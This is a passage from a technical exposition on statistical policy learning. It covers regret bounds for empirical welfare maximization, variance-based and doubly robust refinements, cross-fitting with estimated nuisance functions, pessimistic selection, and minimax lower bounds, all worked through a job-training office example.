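The range also enters through the confidence term. The bounded-difference inequality gives (M/η)·√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), which is 0.245 in this example at 95% confidence. Michel Talagrand's inequality replaces most of it with a variance. Olivier Bousquet published a form with explicit constants in 2002. Let σ² be the largest variance of a person's term under any policy in the class, and let b be the most by which a term can exceed its mean. With probability at least 1 − δ,

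G ≤ E[G] + √(2·(σ² + 2b·E[G])·ln(1/δ)/n) + b·ln(1/δ)/(3n).

The table splits both bounds into parts for the single cutoffs, with σ² = 1.65, b = 20 and E[G] ≤ 0.034.

| Part of the bound on G | Bounded differences | Talagrand's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Average, E[G] | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| Main confidence term | 0.245 | 0.031 |
| Increase due to 2b·E[G] | none | 0.011 |
| Last term, b·ln(1/δ)/(3n) | none | 0.002 |
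| Total | 0.279 | 0.078 |

The main terms have the same form, except that the bounded differences inequality uses b²/4, the largest variance a variable with range b can have, in place of σ². Here that is 100 instead of 1.65.

The part with 2b·E[G] is needed because the policy with the largest overestimate depends on the sample, and its terms may vary more in that sample than in the population. *Offline Multi-Action Policy Learning* uses a related inequality for differences between policies. If no difference exceeds U in absolute value, the expected largest second moment in the sample is at most the largest in the population plus 8U times the Rademacher complexity. This follows from symmetrization and contraction, because squaring is Lipschitz with constant 2U on the interval from −U to U. The last term in Talagrand's inequality accounts for a few extreme observations and shrinks like 1/n.

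When a fair coin assigns treatment and half of people find work, σ² is 0.75 and b²/4 is 1, so the confidence term falls only from 0.0245 to 0.0236. The reduction is much larger for earnings. With a cap of $1 million, the bounded-difference term was about $24,500. If the mean and standard deviation of earnings are both $20,000, Talagrand's inequality reduces it to about $2,050 for single cutoffs.

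The inequality still requires some bound b. Athey and Wager remove this requirement for sub-Gaussian scores, whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. They set every score larger than ln n to zero, apply the inequality with b of order ln n, and show that the discarded part is negligible. The last term is then of order ln(n)/n, which vanishes faster than 1/√n.

### Slices of low-regret policies

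Athey and Wager reduce the variance further in two ways. They start with better scores. Let m(x, d) be the expected outcome of people with characteristics x under treatment d. The doubly robust score is

Γᵢ = m(Xᵢ, 1) − m(Xᵢ, 0) ± (Yᵢ − m(Xᵢ, Dᵢ)) / p(Dᵢ | Xᵢ),

with a plus sign for people who were offered the course and a minus sign for the others. Only the part of the outcome that the model m fails to predict gets a large weight. In the example with distant applicants, the second moment of the score falls from 2.85 to 1.43 even if characteristics reveal nothing about who finds work. If they show that half of the applicants have a 90% chance of work and the other half 10%, it falls to 0.51. The second moment of the inverse-propensity score would still be 2.85.

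These figures apply when m and the propensities are known. If the analyst estimates them, the bound keeps the same form under cross-fitting, which computes each person's score from models fitted to other people's data.

The second reduction comes from the choice of objective. Athey and Wager estimate

A(π) = E[(2π(X) − 1)·Γ],

the welfare of π minus the welfare of the policy that reverses all its decisions. Since 2π(X) − 1 is either 1 or −1, the squared term is Γ² for every policy. All policies share the second moment S = E[Γ²], and the variance for policy π is S − A(π)². So a policy that is much better than its reverse is easier to evaluate than one that makes little difference.

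A slice is the set of policies with regret at most λ. If A* is the value of A for the best policy and S* = S − A*² is that policy's variance, then no policy in the slice has a variance above S* + 4λA*. Athey and Wager define S* as the smallest variance in the class. The two definitions agree unless some policy is worse than its reverse by more than A*.

The argument then has two stages. A bound on the uniform deviation over the whole class shows that, in large samples, EWM almost always picks a policy from a slice with some fixed λ. Within that slice, a second bound uses the smaller variance. The resulting theorem states that in the limit of large n

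expected regret ≤ 60·√( v·S*·(1 + ⌊log₄(S/S*)⌋/9) / n ),

where ⌊·⌋ means rounding down. The VC dimension v may grow with the sample, but more slowly than √n.

The logarithm comes from the size of the cover from which the proof starts chaining. Athey and Wager start from a fine cover rather than a single policy, and they make it finer, and therefore larger, when S is much larger than the variance in the slice. They control the members of this cover with a union bound that uses the slice's variance. The remaining links use the larger S, but they are so short that this adds little.

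Slicing makes little difference to the office's bound. With a fair coin and a course that raises everyone's chance of work from 40% to 60%, S is 1.00 and A* is 0.2, so S* is 0.96 and the bound falls by 2%. The proof could use a slice with λ = 0.4, but that slice contains every policy because none has regret above 0.2. Even if the course raised employment from 10% to 90%, S* would be 0.36, which is more than a quarter of S, and the logarithm would round down to zero. Most of the improvement over M/η comes from using a second moment and from predicting outcomes.

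### Differences between policies

Regret is a difference in welfare, so errors that two policies share cancel. The basic inequality bounds the errors for π* and π̂ separately and loses this cancellation. *Offline Multi-Action Policy Learning* keeps it. Write Δ(π, π′) for the true difference in welfare between two policies and Δ̃(π, π′) for the estimated one. Since π̂ has the highest estimate, Δ̃(π*, π̂) is at most zero, and

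regret = Δ(π*, π̂) ≤ Δ(π*, π̂) − Δ̃(π*, π̂) ≤ sup |Δ̃(π, π′) − Δ(π, π′)|,

where the supremum runs over pairs of policies. The relevant measure of noise is

V* = sup E[(Γ(π(X)) − Γ(π′(X)))²],

where Γ(a) is a person's score for treatment a. Whenever the two policies choose the same treatment for someone, that person contributes nothing.

Suppose that every policy in the class offers the course to the distant applicants, and that the policies differ only in how they treat one group of nearby applicants, who make up 5% of all applicants. Each welfare estimate still contains terms as large as 20, but these terms are the same for all policies, and with inverse-propensity scores V* is only 0.05 × 0.5 × 4 = 0.1. Athey and Wager's S* would still include the noise in all applicants' scores.

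The cancellation also helps when there are many treatments. If the office assigned five courses with equal probability and half of people find work, a person's squared scores sum to 12.5 on average. Comparing two policies involves at most two of each person's five scores, so V* is 5.

The main theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ and for n above some threshold,

regret ≤ (54.4·√2·κ(Π) + 435.2 + √(2·ln(1/δ)))·√(V*/n).

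The constant 435.2 is 54.4·8, where the 8 is what the chaining proof adds to κ(Π), and the last term is Talagrand's confidence term. By the proof's steps, the constant should be 54.4·√2·8 ≈ 615, because the proof drops a factor of √2 between two displays. The threshold depends on δ and on the population, and the theorem gives no way to compute it.

V* cannot always stand alone. As in the class of policies that each treat one of 100 age groups, a correct bound must include a logarithm when different pairs of policies differ on different people. Let g be the largest difference between any two of a person's scores. For a class of VC dimension v, a corrected bound has order

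√( v·V*·(1 + ln(E[g²]/V*)) / n ).

Athey and Wager's logarithm of S/S* serves the same purpose. In the example with the 5% group, no logarithm is necessary, because all disagreements concern the same people and we can leave everyone else's scores out of E[g²]. The 2026 bound by Zhang and colleagues is of this corrected kind.

### A penalty for variance

The bounds so far describe EWM, which ignores how noisy each estimate is. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Batch Learning from Logged Bandit Feedback through Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, change the objective itself. In terms of welfare, their method maximizes

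Ŵ(π) − λ·√(V̂(π)/n),

where V̂(π) is the sample variance of the terms for policy π and λ is a tuning constant. They also cap very large weights, which lowers the variance but biases the estimates.

The justification is an empirical Bernstein inequality, which bounds the error of an average in terms of its sample variance. In the version that Andreas Maurer and Massimiliano Pontil proved in 2009, combined with a union bound, every policy on a finite list satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

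W(π) ≥ Ŵ(π) − √(2·V̂(π)·ln(2|Π|/δ)/n) − 7b·ln(2|Π|/δ)/(3(n − 1)),

where b is the range of the terms. Consider the choice between offering the course to everyone and offering it to everyone except the distant applicants. The variances are 1.65 and 0.70, so the square root is about 0.038 for the first policy and 0.025 for the second. With this penalty, including the distant applicants must raise estimated welfare by at least 0.013 before the office does so. EWM would include them on the slightest advantage, which at this level of noise is often luck.

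To extend the inequality to infinite classes, Swaminathan and Joachims use a single cover at scale 1/n. According to *Offline Multi-Action Policy Learning*, the resulting regret bound has order

√(V·ln N_H(1/n)/n),

where V is the average sum of a person's squared scores. For a class of VC dimension v, ln N_H(1/n) can be as large as order v·ln n. This is the same loss that a single cover caused before. At 10,000 people √(ln n) is about 3, which is less than the constants in the chaining bounds, so the extra logarithm is mainly a defect in the rate. The same paper suggests that an analysis of pairwise differences could also reduce V to V*.

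### Pessimism

A variance penalty can do more than reduce a constant. Suppose that for every policy in the class the analyst knows a margin r(π) with |Ŵ(π) − W(π)| ≤ r(π). The pessimistic rule picks the policy with the highest lower bound Ŵ(π) − r(π). If π̂ now denotes that policy, then

W(π̂) ≥ Ŵ(π̂) − r(π̂) ≥ Ŵ(π*) − r(π*) ≥ W(π*) − 2r(π*).

The first and last steps use the margins, and the middle step holds because π̂ has the highest lower bound. Regret is at most 2r(π*), however noisy the estimates for other policies are. The corresponding bound for EWM is r(π*) + r(π̂), where π̂ is now the policy EWM picks, which tends to have a noisy estimate.

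Suppose, for example, that the office gave the main course to 49.5% of applicants and nothing to another 49.5%, and assigned one applicant in 10,000 to each of 100 specialized courses. With the main course 60% of people find work, and with any other option 40% do. The office must choose one option for everybody. In a sample of 10,000, each specialized course has one participant on average, and each participant's outcome has a weight of 10,000. The estimated welfare of a specialized course is therefore the number of its participants who found work. In practically every sample at least one of the 100 courses has an estimate of 1 or more, so EWM picks a specialized course and has a regret of 0.2.

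A pessimistic office might subtract four standard errors from each estimate. A specialized course with k successful participants has an estimate of k and a standard error of about √k, so its lower bound is positive only if k is at least 17, which practically never happens. The main course has a standard error of 0.009 and a lower bound of about 0.56, so the office picks it.

A margin based only on the sample variance can be too small. If nobody in the sample who took a specialized course found work, the estimate and its standard error are both zero, even if true welfare is 0.4. The last term of the classical empirical Bernstein inequality covers this case, but it grows with the range b of the scores and is useless if propensities can be arbitrarily small.

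*Policy learning "without" overlap* derives an inequality without such a term. With high probability, every policy in the class satisfies

|Ŵ(π) − W(π)| ≤ C(Π)·√(variance estimate for Ŵ(π)),

where C(Π) depends on the Natarajan dimension, apart from constants. The estimates Ŵ(π) use doubly robust scores. The proof relies on self-normalization, which means dividing an error by a measure of its own scale. The idea is easiest to see after symmetrization. With the data fixed and only the signs random, Hoeffding's lemma gives

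P( |Σᵢ εᵢZᵢ(π)| ≥ t·√(Σᵢ Zᵢ(π)²) ) ≤ 2·exp(−t²/2),

no matter how large the terms are. The second, imaginary sample contributes squared terms too, and nobody observes those. If the propensities are known, the analyst can bound them, because for outcomes in [0, 1] the average of Zᵢ(π)² given a person's characteristics is at most 1/p(π(Xᵢ) | Xᵢ). In the example this limits the standard error for a specialized course to 1, whatever its participants' outcomes. The inequality also covers data from adaptive experiments, with a version of symmetrization for dependent observations.

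The resulting regret bound is, up to a constant, C(Π) times the estimated standard error for the best policy. If the propensities of the treatments that π* assigns stay above a fixed level, regret shrinks at the rate 1/√n, even if the data contain almost no information about other policies. The paper proves a matching lower bound, so better coverage of inferior policies could not improve this rate in general.

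This guarantee is weak when the best policy has poor coverage. If one of the specialized courses led to work for 90% of people, the pessimistic office would still choose the main course, with a regret of 0.3. But with about one participant per specialized course, no method could reliably identify the better course.

Pessimism also makes the optimization harder. EWM maximizes a sum over people, which algorithms for weighted classification can do. The pessimistic penalty includes the square root of such a sum, so these algorithms do not apply directly. *Policy learning "without" overlap* approximates the solution by using a search over decision trees to maximize a sequence of simpler objectives. It chooses the size of the penalty by cross-validation, since the theoretical value may not perform best. The paper reports benefits from pessimism in simulations and on 33 real datasets.

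The pessimistic rule may gain nothing over EWM in a well-designed experiment. If the office assigns the course by flipping a fair coin and bases the penalty only on the propensities, the penalty is the same for every policy, so the two rules are identical.

These results require known propensities. If the analyst estimates a propensity of 0.0001 as 0.0002, the weight halves, and the analyst can't detect the error from the outcomes when only one person in the data received that treatment. Existing guarantees for estimated propensities therefore still assume overlap for all treatments.

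## When propensities and outcome models must be estimated

The guarantees so far assume that the analyst knows the propensities. In an observational study, the analyst must estimate them. Suppose the office knows who got an offer but has lost the record of how it assigned the offers. The true propensities are still 1/2, but the office doesn't know that. Statisticians call the propensities p(d | x) and the expected outcomes m(x, d) nuisance functions, because the analyst needs them only to estimate welfare. Their estimates are written p̂ and m̂.

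### Two sources of error

Let W̃(π) be the welfare estimate that uses the true scores, which the office can no longer compute, and let Ŵ(π) be the one that uses estimated scores. By the triangle inequality,

sup |Ŵ(π) − W(π)| ≤ sup |W̃(π) − W(π)| + sup |Ŵ(π) − W̃(π)|.

The bounds in the previous sections apply to the error of W̃, which uses the true scores, but not to the gap between Ŵ and W̃. This gap must be small for all policies at once, because EWM maximizes Ŵ and so tends to pick a policy for which errors in the estimated scores inflate Ŵ.

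With two treatments, adding the gap to the basic inequality gives

regret ≤ [W(π*) − W̃(π*)] + [W̃(π̂) − W(π̂)] + (1/n) Σᵢ (Γ̂ᵢ − Γᵢ)·(π̂(Xᵢ) − π*(Xᵢ)),

where Γ̂ᵢ is the estimated score. Errors in the scores of people whom π̂ and π* treat alike cancel.

### Plugging in an estimated propensity

The simplest approach is to put p̂ into the inverse-propensity formula. Since π̂(Xᵢ) − π*(Xᵢ) is −1, 0 or 1, the last sum is at most the average of |Γ̂ᵢ − Γᵢ| for any pair of policies. Kitagawa and Tetenov use this step to show that the regret bound shrinks at the slower of n^(−1/2) and the rate at which the average score error shrinks. The same holds when predicted treatment effects, m̂(x, 1) − m̂(x, 0), replace the scores.

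An error in the estimated propensity carries over undiminished to the welfare estimate. Suppose half of all people find work with or without the course, and the office estimates the probability of an offer as 0.45 when it is 0.5. The estimated welfare is then about 0.5 × 0.5/0.45 ≈ 0.556 for "offer it to everyone" and 0.5 × 0.5/0.55 ≈ 0.455 for "offer it to no one". The course seems to raise employment by about ten percentage points, and a larger sample with the same error in p̂ would not remove this false effect.

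A correct parametric model, such as a logistic regression with a few coefficients, has an error of order n^(−1/2) and leaves the regret rate unchanged. Flexible methods converge more slowly. Kitagawa and Tetenov use local polynomial regression and obtain a regret rate of n^(−1/(2 + d/β)), where d is the number of characteristics in the outcome function and β is its smoothness, roughly the number of bounded derivatives. With two characteristics and two derivatives, the rate is n^(−1/3).

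These are upper bounds, and Kitagawa and Tetenov leave open whether they are sharp. Taking the absolute value of every error ignores cancellation, and estimating a propensity sometimes makes the welfare estimate more precise. If the office knows that everyone has the same propensity, it can estimate that propensity by the share of applicants who got an offer. The estimate for "offer it to everyone" is then the average outcome among those applicants. Its variance is 0.5/n, compared with 0.75/n when the formula uses the true propensity of 1/2, because the estimated share corrects for a sample with too many or too few offers. Keisuke Hirano, Guido Imbens and Geert Ridder showed in 2003 that weighting by flexibly estimated propensities can be efficient for a single policy. Athey and Wager consider it far from obvious that such results extend to all policies in a class at once.

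### Doubly robust scores

The doubly robust score for treatment a starts with a predicted outcome and corrects it with a weighted prediction error:

Γᵢ(a) = m(Xᵢ, a) + 1{Dᵢ = a}·(Yᵢ − m(Xᵢ, a)) / p(a | Xᵢ).

With two treatments, Γᵢ(1) − Γᵢ(0) is the score from the previous section. James Robins, Andrea Rotnitzky and Lue Ping Zhao developed such scores in 1994. If the analyst uses fixed functions m̂ and p̂ in place of the true ones, the average error of the score among people with characteristics x is

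(m̂(x, a) − m(x, a)) · (p̂(a | x) − p(a | x)) / p̂(a | x).

This is zero if either function is correct, which is why the score is called doubly robust. If both are slightly wrong, the error is a product of two small numbers. If p̂ is again 0.45 and the office predicts an employment rate of 0.55 when the true rate is 0.5, the doubly robust score is off by 0.05 × (−0.05)/0.45 ≈ −0.006 on average. The prediction alone is off by 0.05, and the inverse-propensity term, which is the special case m̂ = 0, is off by 0.056.

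Double robustness does not protect against a failure of unconfoundedness. If caseworkers favored applicants who seemed motivated and the data do not record motivation, the welfare estimates will be wrong even if p̂ and m̂ are as accurate as the data allow.

### Cross-fitting

The formula for the average error treats m̂ and p̂ as fixed, but they depend on the data. A model flexible enough to memorize the sample would give m̂(Xᵢ, Dᵢ) = Yᵢ for every observation. The prediction errors in the sample would then all be zero, so the correction would be zero when it is most needed.

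Cross-fitting prevents this. The office divides its 10,000 people into, say, five folds of 2,000. To score the people in one fold, it estimates m̂ and p̂ from the 8,000 people in the other four. Conditional on the data in those four folds, m̂ and p̂ are fixed functions for the people being scored. The office repeats this for each fold until everyone has a score, then runs EWM once on the full sample.

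The policy π̂ still depends on everyone's data, so cross-fitting does not remove the need for a uniform bound.

### Three products

For treatment a, write m, m̂, p and p̂ for the values of the functions at Xᵢ and a. *Offline Multi-Action Policy Learning* splits the error of the score into three products:

Γ̂ᵢ(a) − Γᵢ(a) = (m̂ − m)·(1 − 1{Dᵢ = a}/p)
+ 1{Dᵢ = a}·(Yᵢ − m)·(1/p̂ − 1/p)
− 1{Dᵢ = a}·(m̂ − m)·(1/p̂ − 1/p).

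To get the error in the estimated difference between two policies, we multiply the error for person i and treatment a by 1, 0 or −1, depending on which of the policies assigns a to i, then average over people and sum over treatments. Let r_m and r_p be the root-mean-square errors of m̂ and p̂ for a new person.

One error term is the product of the outcome error m̂ − m and the noise factor 1 − 1{Dᵢ = a}/p. Given Xᵢ, the noise factor has mean zero because person i received treatment a with probability p. Cross-fitting makes m̂ − m a fixed number for that person, so the product also has mean zero. Within a fold, these products are independent, mean-zero scores, and chaining bounds their weighted average for all policies at once. Their root mean square is at most r_m/√η, so the bound has order κ(Π)·r_m/√(ηn). It shrinks faster than 1/√n whenever r_m tends to zero, however slowly.

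**Noise times propensity error.** By unconfoundedness, Yᵢ − m has mean zero among people with characteristics Xᵢ who received a. The propensity error is again fixed, because the office used cross-fitting to estimate p̂ without person i. If p̂ is also at least η, the same argument gives a bound of order κ(Π)·M·r_p/√(η³n).

**The product of the two errors** does not have mean zero, so a larger sample does not average it away. But a policy can only multiply each person's product by 1, 0 or −1, so the average of the absolute values bounds the effect on every policy simultaneously. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the expected value of that average is at most r_m·r_p/η, however rich the policy class is. Cross-fitting ensures that the errors on the people being scored are typical of the errors on new people.

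In an experiment the propensities are known, so p̂ = p and the only remaining term is the outcome model's error multiplied by mean-zero noise. The outcome model can therefore be badly wrong without biasing the welfare estimates.

### Errors of order n^(−1/4)

If both nuisance functions have root-mean-square errors of order n^(−1/4), the plug-in bound is also of order n^(−1/4). With doubly robust scores, the two terms that multiply one of these errors by noise are of order n^(−3/4), and the product of the two errors is of order n^(−1/4) × n^(−1/4) = n^(−1/2). The regret bound therefore keeps the rate n^(−1/2). Halving it takes four times as many people, compared with 16 times as many for the plug-in bound.

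The main theorem of *Offline Multi-Action Policy Learning* requires the product of the mean squared errors of the propensity and outcome estimates to shrink faster than 1/n, so that nuisance estimation adds nothing to the leading term. In the borderline case, where each root mean squared error shrinks at exactly n^(−1/4), the rate is unchanged but the constant increases.

The condition concerns only the product, so a good model of one function can make up for a poor model of the other:

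| Error of p̂ | Error of m̂ | Plug-in propensity bound | Doubly robust bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/2) |
| n^(−2/5) | n^(−1/5) | n^(−2/5) | n^(−1/2) |
| n^(−1/4) | n^(−1/4) | n^(−1/4) | n^(−1/2) |
| n^(−1/7) | n^(−1/7) | n^(−1/7) | n^(−2/7) |

The best possible root-mean-square error for a function of d characteristics with β bounded derivatives is of order n^(−β/(2β + d)), so the last row corresponds to ten characteristics and two bounded derivatives. With ten characteristics, β must exceed 5 for the errors in both functions to shrink faster than n^(−1/4). Many data sets have more than ten characteristics, and the n^(−1/2) rate then depends on the functions having some simpler structure that the estimation method can find.

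### Uniform coupling

Athey and Wager call the closeness of the feasible and the ideal estimate a coupling. Victor Chernozhukov and colleagues had already proved that, for one fixed policy, the gap shrinks faster than 1/√n. Athey and Wager's lemma extends this to all policies in a class whose VC dimension v may grow with the sample. They assume that the mean squared errors of the outcome model and of the weights are at most a(n)/n^(ζₘ) and a(n)/n^(ζₚ), where a(n) tends to zero and ζₘ + ζₚ is at least 1. They also require the estimates to converge everywhere, not only on average. With ζ for the smaller of the two exponents, the expected value of the largest gap is then of order

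[ a(n) + √(a(n)·v/n^ζ) ] / √n.

(The lemma as printed has a(n) in place of its square root in the second part. The bounds in the proof give the square root, and the conclusions are the same.)

The part without v comes from the product of the two errors. The part with v comes from the products with noise, which can be larger for some policy when the class is richer. If v grows no faster than n^ζ, the whole gap shrinks faster than 1/√n. For a fixed class, the leading part is the same as for a single policy, so searching over infinitely many policies doesn't increase the gap at that order.

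The slower-converging nuisance estimate can also tighten the √n limit on v in their regret theorem. If ζₘ is 0.3, v may grow only like n^0.3 even if the propensities are very accurate. A sample 16 times as large then allows v to be 2.3 times as large, instead of almost four times.

### A test with known answers

Athey and Wager tried the method on data from a randomized evaluation of GAIN, a welfare-to-work program in California. The data covered 19,170 people in four counties, where the probability of treatment ranged from 0.50 to 0.86. They pooled the counties and ignored county membership, which turned the data into an observational study in which they could still look up the true propensities.

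A simple comparison of treated and untreated people gave an average program effect of $208 of income per quarter. Doubly robust scores with estimated nuisance functions gave $141, and scores with the true propensities gave $146, with standard errors below $30, so most of the bias from pooling disappeared.

They then learned depth-two decision trees, with a cost of $140 per treatment. Using the true propensities, they estimated that the tree learned from doubly robust scores had welfare $81 higher than the policy that reverses all its decisions. The tree learned from inverse-propensity scores had welfare $55 higher than its own reverse. Each estimate has a standard error of $28, so this is weak evidence that the doubly robust scores led to a better policy. With the estimated propensities, the differences were $98 and $73, which suggests that some bias remained.

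The nuisance functions and the policy can use different characteristics. White registrants were more likely to receive treatment and earned more without it, so Athey and Wager adjusted for race when they computed the scores. The law forbids using race to allocate the program, so they left race out of the policy trees.

### Which guarantees hold at every sample size

With known propensities, Kitagawa and Tetenov bound expected regret by a constant times (M/η)·√(v/n) for every n. With estimated propensities, they give only a rate, which describes how fast the bound shrinks as n grows but does not bound regret at any particular sample size.

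The two doubly robust theorems hold only once n exceeds a threshold that depends on the unknown population, although they are stated as upper bounds on regret, as finite-sample bounds are. An office with a sample of 10,000 people cannot tell from either theorem whether that is large enough. Athey and Wager describe their bounds as asymptotic and attribute this to the theory of efficient estimation they build on.

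The split into three products is exact at any sample size, so numerical limits on r_m and r_p would give a finite-sample bound. With two treatments and F folds, the textbook chaining constant limits the expected contribution of the score errors to regret to

48·κ(Π)·s·√(F/n) + 2·r_m·r_p/η,

where s is the root mean square of the two products with noise taken together, and η is now a lower bound on p̂. Suppose that r_m and r_p are both 0.05, that all estimated propensities are at least 0.4, and that the office uses five folds. For single age cutoffs, the random-walk argument replaces the chaining term with 4·s·√(F/n) ≈ 0.014, and the product of the errors adds at most 0.0125. Together they add 0.027 to the bound on expected regret. Plugging p̂ into the inverse-propensity formula could add up to 0.125 if half of all people find work.

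At this sample size, the products with noise, which the asymptotic theorems neglect, are the larger part of the bound, partly because the argument bounds each fold of 2,000 people separately.

The office cannot determine r_m from its data. The mean squared prediction error on new people is r_m² plus the variance of outcomes that no model could predict, and the office does not know how large each part is. If half of all people find work and the model's mean squared error is 0.25, the model may be perfect, or it may have missed strong patterns. Comparing models on held-out data shows which one predicts best, but not how large its r_m is.

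A finite-sample guarantee needs an assumption about the nuisance functions, such as a numerical limit on how quickly they can change with the characteristics. For average treatment effects, Timothy Armstrong and Michal Kolesár showed in 2017 that some estimators designed to be optimal in finite samples are also efficient in large ones. Athey and Wager ask whether a similar connection exists for policy learning.

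## Lower bounds and faster rates

For a class of VC dimension v, all the upper bounds so far shrink at the rate √(v/n). A sharper proof or a better method than EWM might give a faster rate. Lower bounds limit both possibilities because they apply to every method that turns data into a policy.

### Effects too small to detect

Kitagawa and Tetenov prove that for any such method there is a population in which expected regret is at least

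½·exp(−2√2)·M·√(v/n) ≈ 0.03·M·√(v/n),

provided that n is at least 16v. This holds even for methods that may choose policies outside the class.

The proof takes v points that the class shatters and divides the population into v equal groups, one at each point. Each person is treated with probability ½. In the office example, half of each group find work without the course. With the course, the share is either ½ + γ or ½ − γ, depending on a separate coin flip for each group. Because the class shatters the points, it contains the policy that treats exactly the groups the course helps.

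Any method does at least as badly on the worst of these 2ᵛ populations as it does on average across them. No method does better on average than majority rule, which treats a group if more than half of its participants found work. We still need to calculate how often majority rule errs.

With 10,000 people and ten groups, each group has about 500 participants. Let γ = √(v/n), or 3.2 percentage points. In a group that the course helps, participants with work outnumber those without by 32 on average, with a standard deviation of 22. Majority rule misjudges about 8% of groups, and expected regret is 0.0025. If the effect is only 1.7 points, majority rule misjudges 23% of groups and regret rises to 0.0038. That is close to the maximum, because larger effects are easier to detect and smaller ones cost less to miss. In large samples the maximum is about 0.12·M·√(v/n), four times the theorem's figure.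 (The printed proof drops a factor of two in one step, but this calculation confirms that the stated constant is valid.)

The upper and lower bounds depend on n and v in the same way, so no method can improve on √(v/n) in the worst case by more than a constant factor. The size of that factor is still largely unknown. For the ten groups, the textbook chaining constant gives an upper bound of 3.5, Manski's upper bound is 0.019, and the lower bound is 0.0038.

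The theorem also doesn't show how the bound depends on overlap, because its construction uses a fair coin. If only a fraction η of people take the course, each group has ηn/v participants, and the same calculation gives a lower bound of about 0.085·M·√(v/(ηn)) in large samples. This has the same order as the upper bound based on the second moment of the scores, so with known propensities the right factor is M/√η, not M/η.

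### Classes that are too rich

A class with infinite VC dimension shatters sets of every size, so the construction can use more groups as the sample grows. With n/16 groups, the lower bound is 0.007·M at every n.

Regret can be even larger with more groups. Suppose there are far more groups than people in the sample, and in each group the course either raises everyone's outcome from 0 to M or lowers it from M to 0. Almost everyone the policy will serve belongs to a group with no data. Any method errs for about half of them, so its regret is close to M/2, about the same as flipping a coin. Stoye's result that the best worst-case rule can ignore the data holds for the same reason.

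A guaranteed rate for a class of infinite VC dimension therefore requires a restriction on the population, such as the bounded density assumed for monotone rules. Bibaut, Chambaz and van der Laan (2020), in *Generalized Policy Elimination*, prove a nearly optimal regret guarantee for such classes when the entropy integral is finite and the learner assigns treatments as data arrive. With two treatments, that integral can be finite only if the covering numbers are computed under the population distribution instead of for the worst list of points.

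### When regret falls faster than the estimation error

The worst population in the lower bound changes with n, but in any one population, regret can fall much faster than the uniform deviation. In the earlier example, treating everyone gives welfare 0.6 and treating no one gives 0.4. EWM picks the wrong policy there only if the estimated difference is off by at least 0.2, which is more than 14 standard errors.

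With a continuum of policies, some are always close to the best one. Suppose the office chooses an age cutoff, and the effect of the course rises linearly with age rank, from −0.2 for the youngest applicant to 0.2 for the oldest. The best cutoff is the median age. A cutoff that misplaces a share u of applicants has regret 0.2u². Only the misplaced applicants affect the estimated difference in welfare between this cutoff and the best one, so the standard error of that difference is about 1.4·√(u/n).

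At u = 0.5 the regret is 0.05 and the standard error is 0.010, so the data easily rule out such a cutoff. At u = 0.1 the regret is 0.002 and the standard error is 0.0045, so EWM may well pick it. The two are equal near u = 0.17, at about 0.006. With eight times as many people, they are equal at half that value of u, and the regret there is a quarter as large, while the uniform deviation falls only by a factor of 2.8.

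### The margin condition

The speed of this improvement depends on how many people have effects near zero. Let τ(x) be the average treatment effect among people with characteristics x. The margin condition states that for some t₀ > 0 and α > 0,

P(|τ(X)| ≤ t) ≤ (t/t₀)^α for all t between 0 and t₀.

Enno Mammen and Alexandre Tsybakov introduced the idea for classification. Kitagawa and Tetenov add the assumption that the class contains the first-best policy, which treats everyone with a positive τ(x) and nobody else. Under both assumptions, they bound EWM's expected regret at every n by a constant times

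(v/n)^((1+α)/(2+α)).

The constant depends on M, η, t₀ and α. A lower bound of the same order also holds, with v − 1 in place of v.

| Effects near zero | α | Rate in n | People needed to halve the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | → 0 | n^(−1/2) | 4 times as many |
| Flat at the crossing, as with τ(x) = −x³ for uniform x | 1/3 | n^(−4/7) | 3.4 times |
| τ(X) has a bounded density | 1 | n^(−2/3) | 2.8 times |
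| A gap: no effects between −t₀ and t₀ | → ∞ | approaches n^(−1) | 2 times |

Neither assumption alone guarantees a faster rate. The √(v/n) lower bound holds even when the class contains the first-best policy, as it does in the construction behind the bound. Now suppose that the course helps two equal groups by about 0.2 each, but the class allows the office to treat only one of them. Nobody's effect is near zero, yet the two policies can have almost the same welfare, and the office may be unable to tell from the data which is better. *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026) also uses both assumptions to obtain fast rates for welfare under the least favorable shift in the population.

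In *On the Lower Confidence Band for the Optimal Welfare in Policy Learning*, Ponomarev and Semenova (2024) conclude that the margin condition fails in the National JTPA Study, because they found statistically insignificant effects for most years of schooling other than those that end in graduation. An insignificant estimate can also result from too little data, but either way it gives the office no grounds for assuming a gap.

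### Localized Rademacher complexity

The ordinary Rademacher complexity includes policies that EWM has almost no chance of choosing. The localized version keeps only those with regret at most r and measures their differences from the best policy:

R(r) = E[ sup (1/n) Σᵢ εᵢ Γᵢ (π(Xᵢ) − π*(Xᵢ)) ],

where the supremum runs over policies with regret at most r. Such slices of the class served earlier to reduce the variance in the bound. Here they change the rate.

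By symmetrization, 2R(r) bounds the average of the largest error within the slice that favors a policy over π*. Up to constants, EWM's regret is then at most the solution of the fixed-point equation

r = C·R(r).

The argument requires R(r) to grow more slowly than r. When a policy's regret is above the solution, it exceeds the likely estimation error in the policy's favor, so the policy is unlikely to have the highest estimated welfare.

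Kitagawa and Tetenov make this precise by dividing errors by regret. For each policy, take the error in its favor and divide it by its regret plus r. Let V be the largest of these ratios. EWM's regret is at most the error in favor of π̂, so if V is below ½,

regret ≤ V·(regret + r) < (regret + r)/2,

which implies that regret is less than r. To bound the average of V, they add up slices whose regret limits grow geometrically. Talagrand's inequality then shows that V stays near its average. The bounded-difference inequality would not do here, since it adds a term of order 1/√n regardless of how similar the policies in the slice are.

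The exponent follows from the margin condition. Suppose a policy disagrees with the first-best policy about a share P of people. At most (t/t₀)^α of all people have effects of size t or less, and the others among the P each lose more than t, so

regret ≥ t·(P − (t/t₀)^α).

Choosing the best t shows that P is at most a constant times r^(α/(1+α)) for every policy in the slice. The localized complexity has order √(v·P/n). Substituting the bound on P gives the equation

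r = C·√(v/n)·r^(α/(2+2α)),

whose solution has order (v/n)^((1+α)/(2+α)).

The estimate √(v·P/n) omits a logarithmic factor, as does the lemma in the published argument. The lemma fails for some classes, such as the class of policies that each treat one of many small age groups. The simplest repair is to replace v with v·ln(n/v) in the upper bound.

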